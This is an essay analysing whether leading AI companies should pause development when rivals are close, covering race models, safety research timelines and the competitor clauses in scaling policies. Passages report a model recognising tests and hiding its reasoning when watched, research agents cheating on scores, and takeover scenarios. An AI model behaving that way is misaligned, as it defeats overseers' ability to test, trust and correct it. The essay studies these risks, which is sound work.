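This symmetry doesn't prove the argument wrong for every company, since one of them may really be the most careful. Asking "what if everyone reasoned like that?" doesn't refute it either. Glover reports the philosopher David Lyons's point that if we describe an act fully, including the fact that others would do it anyway, asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same answer as asking what would happen if one person did.

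The symmetry does show that a company's confidence in its own care is poor evidence of that care, because every company can believe it is the most careful, as Felstead noted, though at most one can be right. A company therefore needs evidence that outsiders can check, such as reports from independent inspectors. It also has a reason to accept a binding agreement, since its excuse for building was that others would build anyway. If it refused an enforceable deal, people would have cause to doubt that this was its real reason.

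### If safety is easy, or very hard

Some critics of Anthropic argue that it hardly matters who leads. If making advanced AI safe is fairly easy, perhaps because a clever enough AI can do the work, any leader will manage it, since no company wants to lose control of its own system. If it is extremely hard, every leader will fail. Either way, they say, the world gains nothing from the careful company staying in front.

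One reply is that some cases fall in between, where a careful company would succeed and a careless one would not. The chances in the table add up to RogerDearnaley's illustrative odds of success, which are 80 percent for the careful leader and 60 percent for anyone else.

| How hard safety turns out to be | Chance of this case | Careful leader succeeds | Another leader succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
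| Easy | 50% | Always | Always |
| In between | 40% | 75% of the time | 25% of the time |
| Extremely hard | 10% | Never | Never |
| All cases together | 100% | 80% | 60% |

*Illustrative numbers, not estimates.*

The whole 20-point advantage comes from the middle row. If the middle cases were only 10 percent likely, the advantage would be 5 points. It would also shrink if the careful company had to hurry to stay in front. If haste cut its success rate in the middle cases from 75 to 50 percent, its overall chance of success would fall to 70 percent, halving the benefit of having it in the lead.

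Amodei believes the middle cases are the important ones. In his November essay, he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. When many companies can build powerful AI, he argues, the risk depends on how they train it, how well they can see inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He says the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy, and that even the best practice Anthropic hopes to spread is "woefully inadequate". On that view, most of the probability belongs in the bottom row until the methods change.

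The easy-or-hard argument also leaves out what people might do with an AI that works as intended. A company could keep control of its system and still sell it without safeguards against bioweapons, and a government could use an obedient system to dominate others. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is partly about such misuse. It gives him a reason to want American companies ahead of Chinese ones, however easy or hard safety is, but it does little to show that Anthropic must stay ahead of Google.

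### Three kinds of race

People who say that a company must go on usually picture an arms race, which one side can win. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, argues that with AI the winner may be the AI itself. Her 2022 essay compares three two-player games. In all three, a player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. The arms race has no other payoffs. In the "suicide race", everyone also loses ten units if anybody builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race", there is a 50% chance of that loss if anybody builds.

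| Game | Both build | You build alone | The rival builds alone | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

*Your average payoff in each case.*

With these payoffs, the game is an arms race if the chance of disaster is below 45 percent, and building is then better whatever the rival does. Above 90 percent it is a suicide race, and building is worse even if the rival is certain to build, because it lowers your payoff by one unit and saves nobody. In between is the mixed game, where the better choice is to do whatever the rival does, so both sides holding back is stable if each trusts the other.

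Grace made up the numbers, and one of them favours racing because it makes losing to the rival as bad as extinction. If the penalty for losing were one unit instead of ten, a player in the mixed game should hold back even when the rival builds. For most of the world, the difference between one American company winning and another winning may be closer to one unit than to ten. But the games also give each side the same chance of causing a disaster, which leaves out the careful company's main claim, that it is less likely to cause one.

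Another of Grace's models does include safety work. A careful player faces a rival that puts everything into speed, and half of the careful player's safety work also helps the rival. Putting all its effort into safety cuts the careful player's chance of winning from 50 percent to zero. With the values Grace chose, the careful player should still do this, because a win by a rival that is halfway to full safety is better than a win by a careful player that raced. This depends on the rival using the safety work, which the contributors to the AI2040 roadmap doubted would happen. Grace concludes that it isn't obvious whether a company in this position should go faster or slower, and that people have been too quick to assume it should race.

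### Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 with posts on X. Stanciuc reports that he was leaving the industry. He left before his stock options vested, according to Kim in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*. Coxon wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

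He also explained why they carry on. At OpenAI, he said, many people had not grasped how much was at stake. At Anthropic, they understood the risks but believed that someone less careful would get there first if they didn't. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him calling this a "hubristic gamble". In the Turkish translation of his posts in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he adds that nobody should launch the gamble from a private company's chat channels, and that rushing to solve alignment should require extraordinary confidence that no better course exists.

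Coxon objects that Anthropic is not certain enough of its premises for a bet of this size, and that it has no right to place the bet on everyone's behalf. The objection doesn't depend on rivals stopping or being as careful as Anthropic. Grace had made the related argument in 2022 that slowing a dangerous technology is a good idea on most views of the world, while racing to build it is good only if one detailed theory is correct.

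He was also an example of Glover's replaceable scientist. According to Indulge Express' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he accepted that his leaving would not by itself slow the race. But his resignation had large side effects. Fortune reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development.

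Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". But he stayed at Anthropic and said it was trying its best. His estimate and Coxon's fears are personal judgements. Still, if Anthropic has no plan, it is harder to explain why having it in front is an advantage, unless being in front helps it find one.

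*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying of Coxon, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but Amodei draws a different conclusion. He wrote in September that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. He calls Anthropic's course a middle way, in which it builds carefully, succeeds commercially and so makes safety something that companies compete on. He also believes that no slowdown should let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

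Infobae objected that the only step Anthropic had promised to take alone was letting outsiders watch it, and that every real slowdown in Amodei's plan depended on somebody else. That was accurate in September, but at the end of November Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks without waiting for its rivals. The delay suggests that Amodei doesn't treat "someone else will build it" as a reason never to slow down. Coxon had called for much more, and thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

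## Are a few months enough to make AI safer?

If a company is one to three months ahead and its rivals don't depend on it, pausing alone can gain it at most that much time. Whether that time is worth having depends on the work the company would do with it. Some safety work takes weeks, and some may take decades.

Amodei rejects the idea of a slowdown in 2023 but wants one now because models can do more. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or carry out significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares looking for dangers in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, and he calls them an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also wants that time for public debate about how society should use AI.

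The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks Amodei relies too heavily on evidence from current models. If AI automates its own development, many years of progress could happen in one, and the resulting systems might be so different that lessons from today's models no longer apply. Amodei and Greenblatt disagree about how much researchers can learn now, but both views imply that researchers learn more from models closer to the dangerous ones.

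In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes progress on safety from evaluating risk. A company can use a pause to make its systems safer or to find out how dangerous they are, and the two take different amounts of time.

### What fits into weeks

Security repairs are probably the best use of a few weeks. Anthropic delayed its next training run mainly to protect the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists some of the work. The company has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also improving its pretraining data and its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises. If an environment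 rewards cheating, the model learns to cheat, but engineers who find the fault can repair or remove the environment.

Much of this doesn't require a pause, because one team can fix software while another trains a model. A delay helps by letting the fixes come first. Thieves can't steal a model's weights before the model exists, and a model won't learn bad habits from an environment that engineers have already repaired. A delay also frees people for this work. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and is now moving more than 100 others.

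Some of the work on Mathur's list will probably take longer than six weeks. Anthropic is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, and it plans to move more of its research into secure environments. Before it trains a model with a significant new algorithm, it also checks whether the algorithm leaves the model safe and possible to monitor, and it will have to repeat that check as long as it keeps inventing them.

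Anthropic also waits 14 days before it uses a new model in research, which gives people time to examine the model. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days to prevent models from developing their own successors without human involvement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. A company that adopted the longer wait alone could use up its whole lead over its American rivals on a single model.

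### When more testing doesn't help

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that a few weeks may improve security without settling whether a model is safe. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, recounts that OpenAI found the model extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests. The testers found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. They told OpenAI they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

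A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test, so another month of the same tests would have revealed little. The testers needed a way to learn how the model behaves when it does not detect a test. Unlike fixing known security flaws, finding one is a research problem, and nobody can say in advance how many months it will take.

### Ten failures in two days each

AI systems can now do some of the research and are very fast on some problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open-weight models. The behaviours included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), revealing private information, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Chen and Kirchner are affiliated with Anthropic.

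For each failure, five AI agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. The agents could build on one another's results. The rules forbade them to train on the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, math skills or ability to follow instructions.

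The score measured the share of the gap that a method closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and a method scored zero if any of those results did not improve.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. In every case, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen, and the selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. But the failures did not disappear, and in side experiments on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 to 29 percent of the gap.

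Chen and colleagues also gave 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods. Their 30 proposals covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers were paid $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, because the humans had a single attempt and could not revise it after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 tries, some of which were bound to be lucky.

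A smaller trial came closer to what a frontier company would do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours trying more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The best set brought the early version to 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten failures. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The early version had already received some alignment training before Sonnet 5 began.

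None of this shows that AI can do alignment research in general within days. The agents could try hundreds of ideas because somebody had already built tests for all ten failures. The agents have no test to measure their ideas against when a failure is new, or so rare in weaker models that nobody has written one. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. They caught the agents cheating on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Those agents weren't trying hard to hide it, and agents that tried harder might be harder to catch.

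The experiment's speed also depended on how quickly each attempt produced a result. Some failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on its own for days. In a three-month pause, a team could run more than 4,000 half-hour trials in a row, but only 30 three-day trials. Running slow trials side by side helps, but then researchers can't use the result of one to design the next. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

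If AI can reduce measurable failures within days, a company hardly needs to pause to work on them. A pause would be worth more for failures that nobody can yet measure, but the experiment doesn't show how long it would take to reduce them.

### What may take years

Researchers would worry less about models that recognise tests if they could see what happens inside those models, which is the aim of interpretability. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei argues that nobody can stop the progress of AI but people can change the order in which they build things. Ideally, tools for looking inside models would come before the models for which they are most needed.

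A lead of a few months is unlikely to be enough to develop such tools from today's methods. Some people fear that solving the whole problem will take even longer. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* asks whether making superhuman AI safe will need 10 to 30 years of research that has to happen in sequence, and whether Anthropic is prepared for the possibility that it may need to pause for ten years or more. If the research does need that long, Amodei's extra year or two would also fall far short. Extra staff speeds up sequential research less than any other kind, and the experiment with automated researchers offers little guidance about it because those agents worked on problems they could attack in parallel.

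Greenblatt's 2025 plans for safety work, which differ in how much time a leader would have, give a sense of what might fit.

| Time for safety work | Who would provide it, in Greenblatt's plans | Work that might fit |
|---|---|---|
| Two to nine months | A leading company acting alone | Security repairs, better training environments, more monitoring, fixes for failures that tests can measure |
| One to three years | A US government determined to protect its country's lead | The same, plus new tests for models that recognise the old ones, and progress on seeing inside models |
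| About ten years | Countries cooperating closely | Some of the research that has to happen in sequence |

*The times are Greenblatt's judgements. The last column is a rough inference from the examples in this section.*

### What Greenblatt thinks a lead is worth

In early 2026 Greenblatt put the overall chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at around 40 percent. He defines a takeover as AI systems gaining most of the world's resources or power by illegitimate means, with or without violence. He thought the chance would be around 20 percent if Anthropic led by three months, a case he called optimistic for the company. He thought it would be "substantially lower" with a lead of two or three years spent well on safety, but he gave no figure and did not expect such a lead.

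These numbers are one person's judgement and aren't based on any experiment or historical record. They also don't show that a three-month lead halves the risk, because the 40 percent covers all possible futures, including ones where a careless company leads, while the 20 percent assumes that Anthropic leads. Some of the difference may come from who leads rather than from the three-month lead.

The AI2040 roadmap's contributors are more pessimistic. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they think takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows their plan. They recommend the plan as the best use of too little time, which is a much weaker claim than saying a few months would be enough.

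A company deciding whether to pause needs to know how much each additional month reduces the risk, which Greenblatt's figures don't show. Suppose each month of safety work cuts the chance of disaster by two percentage points. Three months would then cut it by six points, while letting a less careful company take the lead would raise it by 20 under RogerDearnaley's illustrative odds. On these numbers, the leader should use its lead for safety work but end the pause before it falls behind. Giving up the lead would be justified only if each of the three months cut the risk by about seven points, or if the next company were nearly as careful.

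### Does a pause only move the date?

Sceptics doubt that time gained now is worth much, even if it is real, because of the overhang problem. If progress speeds up after a slowdown, even the partial catch-up described in *How to think about slowing AI* shortens the dangerous last stretch before powerful AI.

Pausing now could reduce the total amount of safety work if the company rushes later. Suppose researchers get four times as much done each month near the danger threshold as they do now, because they have stronger models to study and better AI assistants. A company that pauses for three months today gains three months of work at today's rate. If it then gets through the last stretch one month faster, it loses the equivalent of four months at today's rate.

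The usual reply is to pause later. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that safety work matters most in "critical windows" just before a dangerous capability arrives. Researchers can then experiment on systems close to the dangerous ones and build deliberately flawed models that show the problem they want to solve. AI is also most useful as a research assistant at that point. A slowdown should therefore add as much time as possible inside these windows, although nobody knows exactly when they begin and the value of safety work probably rises gradually.

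The same reasoning applies to slowdowns that governments impose. AI Futures Project regards a mandatory pause on improving frontier models as a stopgap. It says that if catastrophic capabilities still seem far enough away, governments might do better to go straight to milder rules, such as requiring companies to use at least a quarter of their computing power for safety work.

### When to spend the lead

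The best time to pause also depends on the rival. In the earlier example, the leader is 12 months from the danger threshold and three months ahead, and we now also assume that its safety research rises steadily from one unit a month now to four at the threshold. A parallel rival limits the pause to three months no matter when the pause begins. A half-speed follower allows a longer pause, but that pause shrinks as the threshold gets closer.

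| When the leader pauses | Safety work per month | Work gained against a parallel rival | Work gained against a follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months before the threshold | 1 unit | 3 units in 3 months | 15 units in 15 months |
| 6 months before | 2.5 units | 7.5 units in 3 months | 22.5 units in 9 months |
| 1 month before | 3.75 units | 11.25 units in 3 months | 15 units in 4 months |
| At the threshold | 4 units | 12 units in 3 months | 12 units in 3 months |

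*Illustrative numbers. One unit is a month of safety work at today's rate, and each pause is as long as the rival allows.*

The leader gains more by stopping later if its rival is a parallel one, but does best to stop about halfway if its rival is a follower. Other American companies are mostly parallel rivals, so an American leader that pauses alone has reason to do so late in development.

Waiting until the last moment would still be reckless, since nobody can predict the threshold very precisely. The leader can protect itself by stopping a little early and still get most of the benefit. In the table, stopping three months before the threshold gives a leader with a parallel rival 9.75 units of work instead of 12, a loss of less than a fifth.

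The AI2040 roadmap also recommends pausing late, but it makes exceptions. A company might pause earlier if it could no longer control stronger systems, although the roadmap's contributors would accept some risk of losing control to keep more time for the final stage. A company with a large lead could also pause early and still have enough time later. The contributors doubt that developing more capable AI before pausing would speed up safety research much beyond a certain point, because people would have to understand the AI's work before they could trust it. Smarter systems would only add to the work waiting to be checked. If the contributors are right, the advantage of delaying the pause ends at that point.

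Work on seeing inside models takes years and can't fit into a three-month pause at the end, so a company that wants the results by then still has to start long before. It can do so without halting development, by moving some staff and chips from capabilities to safety. This also uses up some of its lead, but more slowly than a halt would.

In September 2026 Amodei worried that within six to 12 months, or by some point between March and September 2027, a swarm of AI agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. In November he wrote that AI development had reached its "most treacherous stretch" and that companies needed to slow down enough to get through it safely. Anthropic's training delay ends in January at the earliest, two to eight months before those dates. The delay comes early for the research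 that benefits most from strong models, but not for security, which has to be in place before there are new weights to steal.

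## What have the companies promised to do when a rival is close?

A company that waits until a dangerous model is nearly finished to consider pausing will face pressure from investors, staff and rivals to continue. To avoid this, leading developers began publishing policies in 2023 that set out in advance which safeguards a model needs once it reaches a given level of ability. The policies are voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each made part of theirs depend on what competitors do.

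### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, defined levels of capability and matched each with required safeguards, which it called AI Safety Levels. The company said it would pause if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

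Anthropic's promise was never quite unconditional. From October 2024, a footnote allowed the company to lower its requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

Anthropic also relaxed some lesser commitments, according to its history of the policy (Anthropic 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, after missing the old deadline by three days. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. Neither change affected the promise to pause.

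On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for fully automating entry-level AI research work, but that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause. Anthropic gave up the promise just as it was becoming harder to show that its models were below the threshold, though the timing doesn't prove that the company was trying to avoid a pause.

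By then, company policies of this kind had served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its competitors do from those it recommends for the whole industry. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and keeps this division.

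The gap between what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for all developers is widest for AI that can automate AI research. It recommends that any developer with such a system make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a major state could steal the weights and use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, log all of its critical development work, systematically test its models' alignment, and publish reports on the results. It expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but says it cannot guarantee on its own that AI this advanced will be safe.

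Anthropic says that, whatever other companies do, it will keep protections at least as strong as its current ones against people using its models to build biological or chemical weapons. By contrast, it says the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap are not hard commitments. One goal in the October roadmap is a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

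Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Holden Karnofsky, a long-standing supporter of such policies who later joined Anthropic, similarly wrote in his October 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* that he would have the whole world pause if it were up to him, but was less sure that a partial pause would help.

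This reasoning is a stronger argument against a long pause alone than against a promise to pause for less time than the company's lead. Anthropic also says that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". So it withdrew a general promise in order to prepare for one case, much of which the 2024 footnote had already covered.

### The commitments related to competitors

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) introduced an appendix of promises that apply only in certain competitive situations. Version 3.4 has three.

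- Anthropic is in the lead: it has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Competitors are careful: Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has developed, or will soon develop, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay as needed until it does.
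- A competitor has a better safeguard: Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and that it could do the same at similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A model also counts if AI progress is at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to the research, automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to bring still faster progress.

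Anthropic has rewritten this definition twice since February. In July it clarified that the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other causes slow it down by as much. For example, if a chip shortage would halve the speed of progress without AI, and AI doubles it again, the overall speed is unchanged, so the promises for highly capable models do not apply.

The threshold may still be close. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had almost doubled in speed by October 2026, mostly because of AI. But METR used a different baseline from the one in the policy, and evidence that the acceleration will reinforce itself is weak, so the estimate doesn't settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

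### What counts as a significant lead, and who decides

Anthropic doesn't say how many months count as a "significant lead" or how near "soon" is. It concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member who oversees the policy, decides how to interpret it. The chief executive and this officer together decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to continue developing or deploying a model. They normally inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, after they have decided.

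Stricter rules apply when Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other companies' systems make its own addition to the risk small. The board and the trust must then explicitly approve the risk report. If Anthropic also judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that affected its decision, and what it has done to press for regulation. Like the old footnote, these rules let Anthropic rely on its rivals' recklessness if it says so, but they add requirements.

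### A leader two months ahead

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model with a serious safety gap, and its nearest rival is two months behind. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead applies only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will *soon* develop such a model. On most readings two months is soon, so Anthropic would not have to delay.

If Anthropic took "soon" to mean a few weeks, the promise would apply, but not for long. A leader that is L months ahead of a parallel rival, and that counts a lead of more than m months as significant, has promised to delay for at most L − m months. If m is one month, a leader two months ahead could resume after one month even if the safety gap were still open. If its nearest rival were a Chinese company nine months behind, the promise could delay it for up to eight months.

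Anthropic's promise also depends on the rival's conduct. If the company two months behind can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, Anthropic has promised to match that, and to delay until it does, even if the rival catches up or overtakes it. Anthropic has made no such promise if the rival is careless. This fits its reasoning, since letting a rival past does more harm when the rival is careless. It also means Anthropic's duty to fix its own safety gap can depend on how well a rival has fixed its own.

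### A company level with its rival

If Anthropic and a rival develop highly capable models at the same time, neither is in the lead, so only the promises about careful competitors and better safeguards can apply.

Anthropic would have to catch up on safety before going on only if every competitor at that level, or about to reach it, were careful. If even one were careless, Anthropic could go on, though it would still have to copy a rival's better safeguards to the extent that it could do so without slowing down.

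The promises are least useful when both companies have serious safety gaps. Neither can then make a strong argument that the risk is contained, so neither would have to delay, even if both had adopted Anthropic's policy. But a joint delay would be most valuable in this situation.

Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in situations the appendix doesn't cover, and version 3.1, from April 2026, clarified that it remains free to do so. Neither statement is a commitment that outsiders could hold the company to.

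### OpenAI's right to adjust

OpenAI's competitor clause covers when the company may relax its requirements, rather than when it will hold back. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities in fields such as cyberattacks into two levels. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too.

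If another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that capability area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are more protective.

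In the post announcing the framework, OpenAI described the trigger as a rival that "releases a high-risk system". The framework itself is broader and would also cover a rival that develops such a system but uses it only internally. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected more generally that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

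Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. When its internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' deployed models already create. The group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework doesn't require a public announcement when a rival's risky model makes OpenAI's own safeguards look sufficient.

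OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, saying that the rules, most of which date from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it said that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity, and it still linked to the April 2025 framework. The rewrite may keep, narrow or drop the competitor clause.

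Constantin also gives a rare figure for how much computing a safeguard uses. OpenAI's new monitoring of its strongest models adds about 20 percent to the computing they need, so the same chips do about 17 percent less useful work. If this applied to all of OpenAI's research computing, and research speed grew with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, it would slow research by about 9 percent. A two-month lead over a parallel rival would then last almost two years. A company can accept a slowdown that small whether or not its rivals adopt the safeguard.

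### Google DeepMind and the OpenAI Charter

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole. Google DeepMind argues that these measures protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others do. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later. Google DeepMind sets no conditions like OpenAI's on how far it may relax its safeguards.

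A much older promise, in OpenAI's 2018 charter, points in the opposite direction. OpenAI said it feared that the last stage of building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for safety. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

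This is the only one of these promises under which a company would give way *because* a rival is close. A short lag makes it easier to trigger, since a rival one month ahead can qualify. But OpenAI decides whether the rival is value-aligned and how likely it is to succeed, and a company that thinks it is more careful than its rivals will rarely decide that one qualifies. In 2026 OpenAI was still competing with both Anthropic and Google.

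| Promise | What must be true of rivals | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 to February 2026 | Nothing, although a footnote from October 2024 allowed looser rules if a rival was reckless | Pauses if its safeguards fall short |
| Anthropic since February 2026, in the lead | Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delays until the risk is contained or the lead is no longer significant |
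| Anthropic since February 2026, careful rivals | Strong evidence that all those at or near that level have the risk contained | Delays until its protection is at least as good |
| Anthropic since February 2026, better safeguard | One has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Tries to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| OpenAI, April 2025 framework | One has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | May relax, but stays more protective than that rival |
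| OpenAI, 2018 charter | A value-aligned, safety-conscious project is close to AGI first | Stops competing and assists |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Whether other developers adopt similar measures | May make its own adoption depend on theirs |

### When everyone's promise is conditional

Conditional promises can reinforce each other, but they can also fail together. If every leading company is careful and can prove it, Anthropic must be careful too, and OpenAI has no grounds to be less careful. This resembles Grace's mixed game, in which each player does best by copying the other.

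OpenAI's conditions limit how far safeguards can fall. Suppose two companies have adopted its clause, and their safeguards score nine and seven out of ten. The company at nine may drop to just above seven, but the company at seven may not drop at all, because its rival's safeguards are stronger. The least careful company's safeguards therefore set the minimum.

A downward spiral happens only if the companies misjudge each other. Suppose both are at nine, but each sees only part of what the other does and scores it at seven, so both drop to eight. If each still scores the other two points too low, it now scores it at six and can drop to seven. The requirement for rigorous confirmation should prevent this, but it's hard to meet when the companies are closed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman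 write that the company makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

Open-weight models are much easier to check. Because they trail the best closed models by four to seven months, OpenAI could have grounds to relax in a given field within months of reaching a dangerous capability itself. It would still have to show that relaxing added little to the overall risk, but that gets easier as more unprotected models appear. If several companies each add a little risk, the total may not be small.

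When one company relaxes its safeguards, it can release another from its commitments. Suppose an open-weight developer reaches a dangerous level of capability without safeguards, and OpenAI relaxes its own in response. If OpenAI can no longer argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals lapses, and Google DeepMind has a reason not to adopt the measures it recommends. None of the three would have broken its word. Anthropic's promise would lapse this way only with highly capable models, but OpenAI's loosening would be enough even if the open-weight developer had not reached that level itself.

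The commitments that still bind the companies apply whatever their rivals do. Anthropic has to publish its reasoning, and it needs approval from its board and trust when it relies on other companies' risks. OpenAI must announce any adjustment it makes under its competitor clause. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, also rules out deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, with no exception for a rival's conduct. But OpenAI sets those levels itself, and the rule mainly covers deployment, so it doesn't settle whether the company would stop training.

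The companies can also rewrite their policies. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Its board approves changes after consulting the trust, and no outsider has to consent. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. One promise, unconditional apart from exceptions in its footnotes, lasted 29 months, and rivals who might have relied on it could not enforce it.

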